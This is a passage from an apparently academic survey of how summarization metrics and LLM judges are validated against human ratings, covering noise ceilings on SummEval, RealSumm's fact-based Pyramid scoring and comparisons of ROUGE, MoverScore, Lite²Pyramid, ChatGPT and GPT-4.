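No metric can be expected to have a correlation above about 0.84, the square root of 0.713, with the expert relevance ratings over all the summaries. Narayanan, working from unrounded figures, gives 0.845. The ceilings for the experts' other dimensions are 0.890 for coherence, 0.943 for fluency and 0.982 for consistency. For the crowd panel, all four ceilings are about 0.91.

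Narayanan takes the ceiling on correlation from Cumlin's *Rho-Perfect* (2026), which estimates it directly from the individual ratings and accounts for some items having noisier ratings than others. The method subtracts the average squared error of the items' mean ratings from the variance of those means, divides by that variance and takes the square root. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) separately derives the same kind of limit.

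The square of the ceiling from Cumlin's method predicts how well the panel's averages would correlate with those of a second, similar panel. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters in half in four datasets of speech, film and music ratings. For one speech dataset, the predicted correlation was 0.798 and the actual one was 0.801. The prediction was least accurate for another speech dataset, where it was 0.258 and the actual correlation was 0.297.

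The ceiling shows how much of a metric's shortfall could come from noise in the ratings. On consistency, the 32B judge's correlation of 0.605 is far below the ceiling of 0.982, so rater noise explains almost none of the shortfall. On relevance, its correlation of 0.594 is closer to the ceiling and nearly equal to the 0.595 between one expert and the other two. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) explains that these are different standards, since matching a single rater means performing like a typical individual, while the ceiling, the square root of the ratings' reliability, is the limit for an ideal model. Sampling noise can occasionally push a result above either one.

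SummEval's expert ceilings may be too high, because the second round of rating may have inflated the correlations between experts. The ceilings also apply only to dataset-level correlation, since system averages contain much less noise.

### Summaries on which the experts agree

A different way to handle noise is to look separately at the summaries on which raters agree. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, grouped SummEval's summaries by how many of the three experts gave the median mark. They then compared that median with the median of repeated scores from several judge models. These are the results for relevance with G-Eval, a method that prompts GPT-4 with a definition and a list of evaluation steps:

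| Experts' marks | Share of summaries | Spearman, judge and experts | Alpha, judge and experts | Alpha among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 100% | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| All three the same | 14% | 0.69 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Two the same | 66% | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| All different | 19% | 0.40 | 0.18 | −0.09 |

The Spearman correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.69 as the experts' agreement increases. For coherence it doesn't rise steadily. It is 0.56 when all three marks differ, 0.51 when two match and 0.61 when all match. Some of the rise may come from a wider spread of ratings. Elangovan and colleagues found that people agree more often on extreme marks, so the unanimous group probably contains more summaries that are clearly good or clearly bad, which are easier for any metric to rank.

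Their main argument concerns the two alpha columns. Where the experts disagree completely, the judge appears to agree with the experts' median better than the experts agree with one another (0.18 against −0.09), but where they are unanimous, it falls far behind (0.30 against 1.00). Data with many disputed items can therefore make a judge look as good as a person. A simulation shows that this can happen even when the judge answers at random, because if two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, any third answer must match one of them.

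However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because selecting unanimous summaries fixes the experts' alpha at 1. Any imperfect judge would score lower, as would a fourth expert. The judge's two scores on these summaries are more informative. Its Spearman correlation is 0.69 but its alpha is only 0.30, which suggests that it ranks summaries fairly well but uses the scale differently from the experts. Elangovan and colleagues saw this with another judge, Mistral Large, which never gave a 1 for coherence and hardly ever a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24 percent of summaries.

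They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, using several kinds of coefficient, and plotting the marks. They also propose a measure that doesn't reduce the raters to a single correct answer. It puts all summaries with the same median expert mark $r$ into a group $B_r$ and compares the distribution of the experts' individual marks in that group, $P^h_r$, with the distribution of the judge's marks, $P^m_r$:

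$$JS_b = \sum_r \frac{|B_r|}{n}\, JS\big(P^h_r \,\|\, P^m_r\big)$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If experts split between 2 and 3 on a group of summaries, a judge that splits the same way scores better than one that always answers 3. But a group's marks can match overall while the judge is wrong about individual summaries. The published code differs from the formula by taking the square root of the divergence and using natural logarithms instead of base 2. On the paper's three-item example, the code gives 0.39 and the formula about 0.25.

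### Why correcting for noise cannot establish validity

Elangovan and colleagues used only the expert marks, so their groups show where three particular people agree. Noise corrections are similarly limited because they use ratings from only one panel. The usual correction divides a metric's correlation by the ceiling to estimate the correlation with noiseless ratings. For the 32B judge and relevance, that gives $0.594 / 0.845 \approx 0.70$ with the experts and $0.073 / 0.907 \approx 0.08$ with the crowd. Both panels pass the reliability check, and the correction gives no basis for preferring either figure.

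If the panels differed only by noise, they would have the same $t$, and their average relevance ratings would correlate at about $\sqrt{0.713 \times 0.822} \approx 0.77$, but the actual correlation is 0.07. Cumlin's prediction for a second panel holds only if its raters have "similar biases". SummEval's panels evidently have different biases, unless the crowd data are faulty.

We can't tell which from the formulas, because they use only the agreement among raters. The quantity $t$ is whatever raters of one kind converge on. If the form asks about relevance but five people rate how interesting the article's topic is, they may agree closely, and $t$ will be interest. Moving every set of marks to the wrong summary, as in the shuffling hypothesis, would not change $R_1$, $R_k$ or the ceiling.

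Judge models can also give consistent scores that don't match the experts'. When Elangovan and colleagues ran Claude 3 Sonnet repeatedly on coherence, its scores agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.83 but with the experts' median at only 0.24. Comparing runs can reveal random errors, which change from one run to the next, but not systematic errors, which recur in every run.

Evidence that a panel's ratings are valid has to come from something other than agreement among its raters. Narayanan suggests checking whether the ratings separate the systems, since a panel that sees no difference between summarizers is useless for ranking them. The crowd panel fails this check. But passing it proves little, because systems also differ in traits unrelated to quality. Grouping SummEval's summaries by system gives an eta-squared of 0.339 for the logarithm of their length, as high as the experts'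 best value, so a panel that rated only length would pass easily. Planted errors, like those in the *LongEval* test, provide stronger evidence because the right answer is known in advance. SummEval has no such items, although its experts gave a low fluency mark to the summary containing the word "camera" three times.

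## RealSumm: counting facts shared with a reference summary

SummEval's raters scored their impressions of a summary from 1 to 5, and the ratings of its two panels were almost uncorrelated. For RealSumm, Bhandari and colleagues asked a narrower question that leaves less room for taste. They broke each reference summary into short facts and had crowdworkers mark which ones a system's summary conveys. The human score is the share of facts marked.

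### From several references to one

This procedure is a simplified form of the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004). In the original method, several people summarize the same documents, and annotators look for facts that recur in these reference summaries. Each fact becomes a semantic content unit (SCU), weighted by the number of references that contain it. In one example, all four references mention that two Libyans were accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so this SCU has a weight of 4. Only three mention that the indictment came in 1991, which gives that SCU a weight of 3. Sorted by weight, the units form a pyramid with a few widely shared facts at the top.

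To score a new summary, an annotator adds up the weights of its SCUs and divides by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach. Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and several of weight 3. A summary with three units, of weights 4, 3 and 1, totals 8. The highest possible total for three units is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, so the score is 0.73. A fact that no reference mentions has a weight of 0 but still counts as a unit, so adding such facts lowers the score.

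The full method requires trained annotators. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, adapted it for crowdworkers, who checked each summary against a sample of unweighted SCUs. When they scored eight systems a second time, the scores changed by 10 percent on average, compared with 24 percent in an earlier study where crowdworkers rated summaries as a whole.

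CNN/DailyMail has only one reference per article, so every SCU would have the same weight. Bhandari and colleagues therefore used a simple proportion. If the reference for article $i$ has $N_i$ SCUs, the human score of system $j$'s summary is

$$h_{ij} = \frac{\text{SCUs present in the summary}}{N_i}$$

Rankings based on a single reference can be unreliable. Nenkova and Passonneau ranked five human-written summaries using pyramids built from different numbers of references, and compared each ranking with the one from a nine-reference pyramid. The average Spearman correlation was 0.41 with one reference and 0.87 with four, and they recommend using four or five. Their test covered only three sets of documents, and good human summaries are probably harder to rank than the outputs of systems of uneven quality. Using one reference is a bigger problem for RealSumm's sample-level correlations than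 for its system-level ones, because averaging over 100 articles evens out much of the effect of each writer's choices about what to include.

### Seven facts out of thirteen

Bhandari and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a story about a football match in which Bayern Munich beat Porto 6–1. They divided the story's reference summary into 13 SCUs, and the crowdworkers found seven of them in BART's summary.

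| Present | Absent |
|---|---|
| Bayern beat Porto | Pep Guardiola manages Bayern |
| They won 6–1 | They reached the semi-finals |
| They won in the Champions League | They went through 7–4 on aggregate |
| They won on Tuesday | Thomas Müller passed Mario Gómez in goals |
| They progressed in the competition | Müller led the celebrations after the game |
| Müller scored his 27th Champions League goal | He used a megaphone |
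| He is the competition's leading German scorer | |

The score is 7/13, or about 0.54. All the SCUs have equal weight, so the megaphone counts as much as the result of the match. A summary that contained everything except the first four facts in the left column would score 0.69, well above BART's summary, without mentioning whom Bayern beat or by how much. With several references, the megaphone would probably have had a low weight.

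BART's summary also included the stadium's name, but this didn't raise its score because the reference doesn't mention it. The summary never stated that Bayern had gone through to the next round, but the workers generously marked "progressed in the competition" as present, presumably because the team had won.

Bhandari and colleagues limited each SCU to two or three entities so that a summary could get credit for part of a sentence, but each unit is still scored all or nothing. In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar protocol in which one unit states that a British firm developed a vaccine. A summary that mentions the vaccine's development but not the firm gets no credit for that unit. They also object that nobody has defined precisely where one unit ends and the next begins, so two annotators can produce different lists from the same reference.

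### Articles, systems and crowdworkers

Bhandari and colleagues chose the 100 articles from the 11,490 in the CNN/DailyMail test set. To include both easy and hard ones, they sorted the test set by the average ROUGE-1 score of the systems' summaries, assuming that a low average indicates a hard article. They cut the list into five equal bands, split each band into four parts by how much an article's scores varied, and drew one article at random from each part. This gave them 20 articles, and they repeated the process with ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and MoverScore to reach 100. The result is not a simple random sample, which matters when calculating confidence intervals.

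RealSumm includes 25 systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive. Some, including BART, T5 and BanditSum, are also in SummEval. The total counts variants of the same system separately, as Bhandari, Gour and colleagues note in the data's README, so the set is less diverse than 25 distinct systems would be.

Bhandari and colleagues wrote the SCUs themselves, because crowdworkers would have found it hard to extract every fact. Each reference had at most 16 SCUs, and the average was about 10.5. Four crowdworkers then checked each of the 2,500 summaries against the full list, producing 10,000 annotations. For each article, the researchers discarded the annotations of the worker who had disagreed with the majority on the most SCUs. This left 7,742 annotations, with three for about nine in ten summaries and four for the rest. A majority vote decided whether an SCU was present, and a tie counted as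 absent.

After this filtering, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66 overall, 0.72 for abstractive summaries and 0.57 for extractive ones. Bhandari and colleagues had expected the extractive summaries to be easier to read and to match against the SCUs, so they had paid less for them. Discarding the worker who disagrees most is bound to raise alpha, just as the experts' second round raised it in SummEval. But the labels don't seem to depend much on the voting. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (Zhang and Bansal, 2021) replaced the majority vote with the marks of one randomly chosen worker. Its own metric's sample-level correlation with the human scores was 0.63 in all three attempts, compared with 0.64 for the majority vote.

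### What the score leaves out

The score does not measure fluency or coherence. A list of disconnected facts in random order would score as well as a readable paragraph with the same content.

It also ignores errors, unless they replace a fact from the reference. *MDSEval* (2025) wrongly describes RealSumm as a test of factual consistency with the source. RealSumm's crowdworkers checked summaries only for facts from the reference. A summary could convey all 13 facts about the Bayern match, add an invented red card and still score 1.

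Even summaries copied from the article can mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries from 16 extractive systems, with several systems' outputs taken from RealSumm's data. About 30 percent of the summaries had a problem such as a pronoun that referred to nothing or a false connection between two passages. In a story about an expedition to remove rubbish from Mount Everest, one system put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit. Two oracles that choose passages to maximize ROUGE against the reference had the most problems.

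RealSumm's score also doesn't penalize extra length, because it measures only recall. As *QAPyramid* points out, a "summary" that reproduced the whole article would get a perfect score. Length also affects comparisons between real systems. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar protocol to 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. GSum's summaries conveyed 44.5 percent of the units and averaged 78 words, while GLOBAL's conveyed 36.4 percent and averaged 56 words. With a penalty for exceeding the reference's length, the scores were 34.9 for GSum and 34.1 for GLOBAL.

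A summary gets no credit for important content that the reference lacks. To test how much this matters, Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 12 systems' summaries of 100 articles on how well they covered the article's important information and how similar they were to the reference. The system-level Pearson correlation between the two ratings was −0.25. ROUGE-1's system-level Kendall correlation was 0.84 with the similarity ratings and −0.21 with the coverage ratings.

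The workers who rated coverage may simply have preferred longer summaries, since their ratings correlated at 0.88 with summary length and at 0.93 with ratings from workers who had not seen the article. The experiment therefore doesn't show that similarity to the reference is the worse standard, only that a metric can do very well by one standard and fail by the other. Because RealSumm uses the reference, it favors metrics that also use it and disadvantages a judge model that rates general quality.

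### Four experiments and their contrast with TAC

Bhandari and colleagues used these scores to test eight metrics: BERTScore, MoverScore, JS-2, three versions of ROUGE, and two others that match word or sentence vectors. JS-2 compares how often each pair of adjacent words occurs in the summary and in the reference. They used the recall version of a metric where one existed, since the human score also measures recall. They repeated every experiment on the TAC data from 2008 and 2009, and analyzed RealSumm's extractive and abstractive systems separately and together.

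| Task | Results on TAC | Results on RealSumm |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking all systems | MoverScore and JS-2 do best | ROUGE-2 does best; MoverScore and JS-2 do badly |
| Ranking the top systems | ROUGE-2 gets worse as the group shrinks | ROUGE-2 holds up within each type of system, but all metrics get worse when the types are mixed |
| Comparing two systems | MoverScore and JS-2 do best | ROUGE-2 does best for abstractive systems, ROUGE-1 for extractive ones |
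| Ranking summaries of one article | MoverScore and JS-2 do best | The ROUGE metrics do best |

The first experiment measured system-level Pearson correlation. Bhandari and colleagues compared pairs of metrics with Williams's test, which accounts for both correlations involving the same human scores. ROUGE-2 was significantly better than every other metric on the abstractive systems and on the full set. On the 11 extractive systems, no metric was significantly better than the rest.

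The second experiment included only the $k$ systems with the highest human scores and recalculated the correlation as $k$ decreased. This imitates the situation of a researcher testing whether a new system beats the best existing ones. On TAC 2008 and on RealSumm's mixed set, the correlations fell and became negative for small $k$. ROUGE-2's correlation stayed high for the abstractive systems at every $k$, and the correlations of all three ROUGE metrics improved for the extractive systems. One possible reason is that a metric can rank the systems of each type correctly but overrate one type as a whole.

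These curves are based on few systems, and Bhandari and colleagues did no significance tests on them. A falling curve also doesn't show that metrics have special difficulty with good summaries. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, reexamined Peyrard's finding that metrics disagree with one another about high-scoring summaries. It found the same disagreement in any narrow range of scores, including low ones, and suggests that summaries with similar scores are hard to rank. Keeping only the top $k$ systems also narrows the range, so the same explanation may apply to the falling curves.

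The third experiment tested whether a metric agrees with human scores on which of two systems is better. For each pair of systems, Bhandari and colleagues used bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing 100 articles at random from the 100 available, with repeats allowed, and comparing the systems' average human scores. If one system scored higher with 95 percent confidence, they labelled it the winner. Otherwise, they labelled the pair undecided. They then labelled the pairs the same way using each metric's scores, and used an F1 score over the three possible labels to measure how well the metric's labels matched the human ones.

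Unlike a correlation, this test penalizes a metric for showing one system to be better when the human scores are inconclusive. The penalty is fair if the two systems are equally good. But 100 articles may be too few for the human scores to confirm a small difference, and a metric that correctly detects it would still lose credit. Bhandari and colleagues are inconsistent about the result for extractive systems. Their summary table lists ROUGE-1 as the most reliable metric, but in the text they recommend ROUGE-2 for all the RealSumm data.

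The fourth experiment measured sample-level correlation. This matters to developers who train a system by rewarding it for each high-scoring summary, because the reward has to be right for individual summaries. For the extractive systems, most metrics correlated better with human judgment at sample level than at system level, and the difference was most striking for MoverScore.

### How MoverScore can score both 0.05 and 0.74

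On the 11 extractive systems, MoverScore's Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.05 at system level and 0.74 at sample level. Noise that remains after averaging could produce such a gap, and so could a small but constant bias, as this invented example shows. Each cell lists the scores of systems 1, 2 and 3.

| Article | Human scores | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, 9 | 3, 4, 8 |
| B | 5, 8, 3 | 6, 7, 2 |
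| C | 8, 2, 6 | 9, 1, 5 |
| System average | 5, 5, 6 | 6, 4, 5 |

The metric's score is the human score plus 1 for system 1 and minus 1 for the other two systems. Its correlations on the three articles are 0.97, 0.90 and 0.98, so its sample-level correlation is 0.95. Its system-level correlation is exactly 0, and it ranks system 1 first although people prefer system 3.

On any one article, the human scores differ by five to seven points, so the bias hardly changes the ranking. The averages differ by only one point, less than the two-point advantage the bias gives system 1.

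It is unclear what bias MoverScore might have. It has no recall version, so it could be giving lower scores to systems that write long summaries, while the human score favors them. But experiments in *Automatic Text Evaluation through the Lens of Wasserstein Barycenters* (2021) suggest that this is not the whole explanation. On the same extractive systems, the recall version of BERTScore also correlated well with human scores on single summaries, but its correlation fell below 0.20 at system level. The F1 version correlated weakly on single summaries, but its system-level correlation was close to ROUGE's.

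The 0.05 is also uncertain, since it comes from only 11 systems, on which the metrics did not differ significantly under Williams's test. For all 25 systems, Zhang and Bansal report MoverScore correlations of 0.44 at system level and 0.39 at sample level, which are still weak but no longer far apart.

### Replacing the crowdworkers with a model

Zhang and Bansal wanted to automate the procedure behind RealSumm. Their metric Lite²Pyramid keeps the human-written SCUs but replaces the crowdworkers with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another. Lite³Pyramid also extracts the facts automatically by splitting each reference sentence into short statements built around a verb. An intermediate version uses human-written SCUs only for the half of sentences hardest to split.

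Zhang and Bansal compared these with 15 older metrics on TAC 2008 and 2009, RealSumm and a new dataset, PyrXSum. PyrXSum covers 100 news articles with very short reference summaries and the outputs of 10 abstractive systems, and they scored it in the same way as RealSumm. The table gives Pearson correlations at the system level, then at the sample level. Its two Lite metrics were trained only on TAC 2008. S3, an older metric, was trained on human scores from both TAC years, so its TAC figures are not a fair test.

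| Metric | TAC 2009 | RealSumm | PyrXSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.93 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.53 | 0.98 / 0.52 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.96 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 0.53 |
| METEOR | 0.95 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.54 | 0.99 / 0.58 |
| S3 | 0.96 / 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.48 | 0.97 / 0.57 |
| MoverScore | 0.97 / 0.74 | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.98 / 0.57 |
| Lite³Pyramid | 0.99 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.53 | 0.97 / 0.56 |
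| Lite²Pyramid | 0.99 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.61 | 0.99 / 0.71 |

Lite²Pyramid has the highest sample-level correlation on all three datasets, partly because it checks summaries against the same SCUs that the human raters used. More surprisingly, it reaches only 0.61 on RealSumm. When Zhang and Bansal trained the model on RealSumm's labels and tested it on other articles from the dataset, the correlation rose only to 0.64, and the model still mispredicted 18 percent of the crowdworkers' marks.

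At system level, much cruder methods do almost as well. Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, gave the same kind of model whole reference sentences instead of SCUs. On RealSumm, the system-level correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.93, and random phrases of three to five words gave 0.90. At sample level, the correlations were 0.59 with SCUs, 0.48 with sentences and 0.36 with random phrases. Dividing the reference into facts helps to rank summaries of the same article, but adds little when scores are averaged over 100 articles. A system-level correlation above 0.9 on RealSumm is therefore weak evidence that a metric recognizes individual facts.

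### Is there really no best metric?

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that no metric is best on every dataset and that researchers should choose one to suit their data and purpose. Zhang and Bansal's results support the first conclusion. MoverScore is among the best of the older metrics on TAC 2009 but has the lowest system-level correlation of all on RealSumm, so a metric that does well on one dataset may do poorly on another.

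It is less certain that modern systems caused the change. TAC's summaries each cover a group of documents and have four references, whereas RealSumm's cover one article and have one. The two datasets also differ in their systems, human scoring and summary length. PyrXSum, like RealSumm, has recent neural systems and a single reference, yet MoverScore does well on it. MoverScore's system-level result there means little, because the systems' human scores range from 0.07 to 0.31 and nearly any metric can tell them apart. But its sample-level correlation of 0.57 is also within 0.01 of the best older metric's.

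The contrast with TAC 2009 is doubtful for another reason. Bhandari and colleagues found that ROUGE did poorly on TAC 2009 at system level, and that ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore had negative sample-level correlations. Zhang and Bansal obtained sample-level correlations of 0.66 to 0.70 for the same three metrics and system-level correlations above 0.9. Such a large gap suggests that the two teams processed the data or calculated the scores differently. Neither paper explains the gap, so claims about how metrics behave on TAC 2009 need checking until someone does.

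It is also easy to read too much into this conclusion, because several metrics can remain usable even if the best one changes from dataset to dataset. On the three datasets in the table, METEOR is never more than 0.03 below the best of the 15 older metrics at either level. S3 was trained on TAC and still has the highest system-level correlation on RealSumm, which doesn't fit well with a general warning that metrics overfit to old data. For someone without human ratings of their own, a metric that is consistently near the top is more useful than one that comes first on a single dataset.

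This consistency applies to only one kind of human judgment, because in all these datasets people scored summaries by the facts shared with references. On SummEval, where experts rated coherence directly, METEOR's system-level tau was only 0.24.

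## One judge model tested on all three datasets

RealSumm's human scores depend on the reference summary, whereas the raters for SummEval and NewsRoom judged each summary against its article. This difference can determine which metric looks best. In early 2023, Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and older metrics on all three datasets. ChatGPT did best on SummEval, BARTScore on NewsRoom and ROUGE-1 on RealSumm, where ChatGPT came last.

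### Four prompts

Wang and colleagues used two rating scales, 0 to 100 and one to five stars, each with and without the reference summary. All four prompts named the task and the quality dimension, briefly defined the dimension and described the ends of the scale. For consistency, 0 meant "inconsistency" and 100 meant "perfect consistency". The article and the summary followed. The prompts with a reference placed it between them under the label "Human reference", with no instructions for ChatGPT on how to use it.

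ChatGPT replied with a score and a short explanation, and simple rules extracted the score. In one example, a summary about Usain Bolt joining Jamaica's relay team contains a garbled sentence that makes Bolt sound like a sports official. When asked to rate the summary's consistency, ChatGPT cited "some minor inaccuracies and omissions". Omissions aren't factual errors, but the prompt encouraged this confusion by asking whether the summary reproduces all facts accurately. GPT-4 similarly lowered scores for reasons unrelated to the dimension it was rating, according to *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023).

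Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT through its public website, in late February and mid-March 2023, because OpenAI did not yet offer a programming interface for it. They kept the default settings, under which answers can vary between runs, and warn that the results are hard to reproduce.

### A different winner on each dataset

The table gives Spearman correlations at sample level, then at dataset level. For SummEval and NewsRoom, each is an average over the four dimensions. The fine-tuned BARTScore uses BART further trained on CNN/DailyMail summaries and on paraphrases.

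| Metric | SummEval | NewsRoom | RealSumm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.192 / 0.176 | 0.119 / 0.109 | 0.498 / 0.533 |
| BERTScore | 0.224 / 0.237 | 0.152 / 0.174 | 0.441 / 0.503 |
| BARTScore | 0.286 / 0.288 | 0.650 / 0.626 | 0.441 / 0.467 |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned | 0.379 / 0.387 | 0.621 / 0.601 | 0.471 / 0.499 |
| ChatGPT, 0–100 | 0.425 / 0.368 | 0.504 / 0.451 | 0.173 / 0.185 |
| ChatGPT, stars | 0.417 / 0.385 | 0.460 / 0.423 | 0.145 / 0.170 |
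| ChatGPT, 0–100, with reference | 0.402 / 0.378 | 0.439 / 0.394 | 0.184 / 0.276 |
| ChatGPT, stars, with reference | 0.411 / 0.385 | 0.443 / 0.402 | 0.195 / 0.224 |

SummEval is the only dataset where the best metric differs between sample level and dataset level. At sample level, all four ChatGPT prompts beat every other metric. At dataset level, the fine-tuned BARTScore is ahead by 0.002. Its lead comes from consistency and fluency, on which most summaries have nearly full marks, while ChatGPT remains clearly ahead on coherence and relevance.

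A lead of 0.002 means little, and its size depends on the coefficient used. At dataset level, ChatGPT's best prompt beats the fine-tuned BARTScore by 0.452 to 0.431 on Pearson and by 0.331 to 0.291 on Kendall. The Kendall comparison probably overstates ChatGPT's advantage. Kendall's tau is typically about two thirds of Spearman's coefficient for finely graded scores, but the two are equal if both the metric and the raters use only two values. ChatGPT's star ratings take only five values, so its tau is closer to its Spearman coefficient than BARTScore's tau is to its own.

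Fine-tuning BARTScore on CNN/DailyMail raises its correlation with human judgment on SummEval but lowers it on NewsRoom. SummEval's articles come from CNN/DailyMail, and BART is one of the systems it evaluates. A summarizer generates text to which it assigns high probability, and BARTScore measures the probability that a closely related model assigns to that text. The metric may therefore favor BART's summaries, which would raise the correlation on SummEval because the experts rated BART among the best systems.

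On NewsRoom, including Fragments, the oracle that copies the reference's words, lowers ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgment. This doesn't affect BARTScore, which Wang and colleagues calculated from the article instead of the reference. But BARTScore's success may be partly due to the choice of systems. BART's developers trained it to restore damaged text, so before fine-tuning it should assign a very high probability to text copied from its input. NewsRoom's two highest-rated systems, Lede-3 and TextRank, copy whole sentences. If BARTScore mainly rewards copying, it should do worse on a dataset whose best systems paraphrase.

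### How much the prompt matters

*Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) repeated two of these comparisons under more controlled conditions. It used the API with temperature set to zero and asked ChatGPT to score all four dimensions at once from 1 to 5, without defining them. ChatGPT again led on SummEval and trailed BARTScore on NewsRoom. Its average correlation on SummEval was 0.46 at both levels, so the earlier disagreement between levels may depend on the prompt.

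ChatGPT also scored the summary that confuses the columnist Paul Merson with the player Andros Townsend, giving it 2 on every dimension. When the prompt included definitions, it gave 2 for relevance, 1 for consistency, 2 for fluency and 1 for coherence, all within one point of the expert averages. But both times ChatGPT's explanation mentioned only the false claim that Townsend scored, not the confusion between the two men, so a mark can be about right even if the judge has missed an important error.

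Adding both definitions and the step-by-step instructions from the human evaluation made the results worse. The average sample-level correlation fell only from 0.46 to 0.40, but the system-level correlation dropped from 0.83 to −0.15 for consistency and from 0.90 to −0.08 for relevance. A constant bias toward certain systems could cause this, as in the invented example that explained MoverScore earlier. Missing data could also be a cause, because Gao, Ruan and colleagues treated unusable answers as missing, and these may have been more common for some systems than others.

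The numbers on a rating scale can also affect a judge model's scores. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) asked judge models to rate SummEval summaries on four five-point scales, numbered 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. The scales differ only in their labels, but the judges' bias depended on which scale they used.

### Does overlap with the reference explain RealSumm?

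Wang and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's poor result on RealSumm to "lexical biases". They argue that ROUGE has an advantage there that it lacks on SummEval and NewsRoom, because RealSumm's human scores depend on the reference.

RealSumm's crowdworkers looked for facts from the reference, and a paraphrase could get full credit. Shared words are still a good guide to shared facts on RealSumm because many of its systems copy from the article, and the reference often uses the article's words too. If this explanation is right, ROUGE should lose its advantage when systems paraphrase more. Zhang and Bansal's results fit this prediction. At the sample level, ROUGE-1 beats BERTScore on RealSumm, but BERTScore does better on PyrXSum, whose systems are all abstractive.

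Seeing the reference improves ChatGPT's correlation with human judgment on RealSumm, but only slightly. At sample level, the correlation rises by 0.01 on the 0–100 scale and by 0.05 on the star scale. At dataset level, the gains are 0.09 and 0.05. On NewsRoom, adding the reference lowers the correlation in every case, and on SummEval it lowers it or makes almost no difference. This pattern supports the explanation that the reference is what matters on RealSumm, but even with the reference, ChatGPT remains far behind ROUGE-1, probably because it was never prompted to score a summary by how much of the reference it covers.

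The explanation also fits the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, in which ROUGE-1 matched ratings of similarity to the reference but not ratings of how well a summary covers the article. However, ROUGE isn't always the best metric when people score content. On *UniSumEval* (2024), a dataset that covers several kinds of text, ROUGE and BERTScore generally agree with human completeness scores less than judge models do.

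Several other causes could have contributed to ChatGPT's result on RealSumm:

- **The quality in the prompt.** Wang and colleagues do not state which dimension they asked ChatGPT to rate on RealSumm. A judge asked about relevance or overall quality might mark down a long, padded summary, while RealSumm's human score ignores padding.
- **The systems.** Some of RealSumm's extractive systems produce disjointed summaries that still contain many of the reference's facts. ChatGPT may have penalized these. Separate correlations for extractive and abstractive systems would help to show whether it did.
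- **The articles.** These are a less likely cause. RealSumm's sample covers easy and hard articles evenly, so it should resemble the CNN/DailyMail test set about as well as SummEval's random one does.

The cleanest test would be to have people score the same summaries both by overall quality and by facts from the reference, and then run ChatGPT on them. The existing ratings don't allow this because two samples of 100 articles from such a large test set would share only about one article on average.

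### Asking the judge the raters' question

A more practical test is to give a judge model the same task as RealSumm's crowdworkers, which is to look for the reference's facts in the summary. If ChatGPT failed because it was given a different task, this judge should do much better.

Fu and colleagues tried a version of this in 2023 with GPTScore. Like BARTScore, it measures how probable a language model finds the summary, but the model also receives an instruction that names the quality of interest:

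$$\text{GPTScore}(h) = \sum_{t} w_t \log p\big(h_t \mid h_{<t},\, T(d, a, S)\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the summary's token at position $t$, and $h_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The prompt $T$ combines a task description $d$, a definition of the quality $a$ and a text $S$, such as the article or the reference. The weights $w_t$ are all equal.

For RealSumm, the definition was how many semantic content units from the reference the summary covers. With one GPT-3 model, adding the instruction raised the sample-level Spearman correlation from 0.36 to 0.45, close to ROUGE-1's 0.46 on the same data. That gain was unusually large, since the average across the 19 models Fu and colleagues tested rose only from 0.37 to 0.40. A small GPT-2 model reached 0.42 without any instruction. A language model can therefore come close to ROUGE-1 on RealSumm, but the instruction usually contributes little to that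 result.

Gao, Ruan and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same question as the human raters. For each SCU, it answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the summary conveyed it, and it agreed with the human label 64 percent of the time. That may be hardly better than answering "No" every time. In the similar annotation by Liu and colleagues, summaries from two systems conveyed 36 and 45 percent of the units, so "No" would have been correct for 64 and 55 percent. The model that Zhang and Bansal trained on RealSumm's labels was right 82 percent of the time. Being asked a different question from the raters therefore does not fully explain ChatGPT's poor results in 2023.

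GPT-4 did much better. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo check which of RealSumm's human-written facts appeared in each summary, and used the share it found as the score. It also tested this method with facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the reference, and compared the results with G-Eval, which asks GPT-4 to rate a summary on a general dimension. The table shows Spearman correlations with RealSumm's human scores.

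| Metric | Dataset-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.461 | 0.516 |
| BERTScore | 0.443 | 0.619 |
| BARTScore | 0.199 | 0.653 |
| G-Eval | 0.295 | 0.908 |
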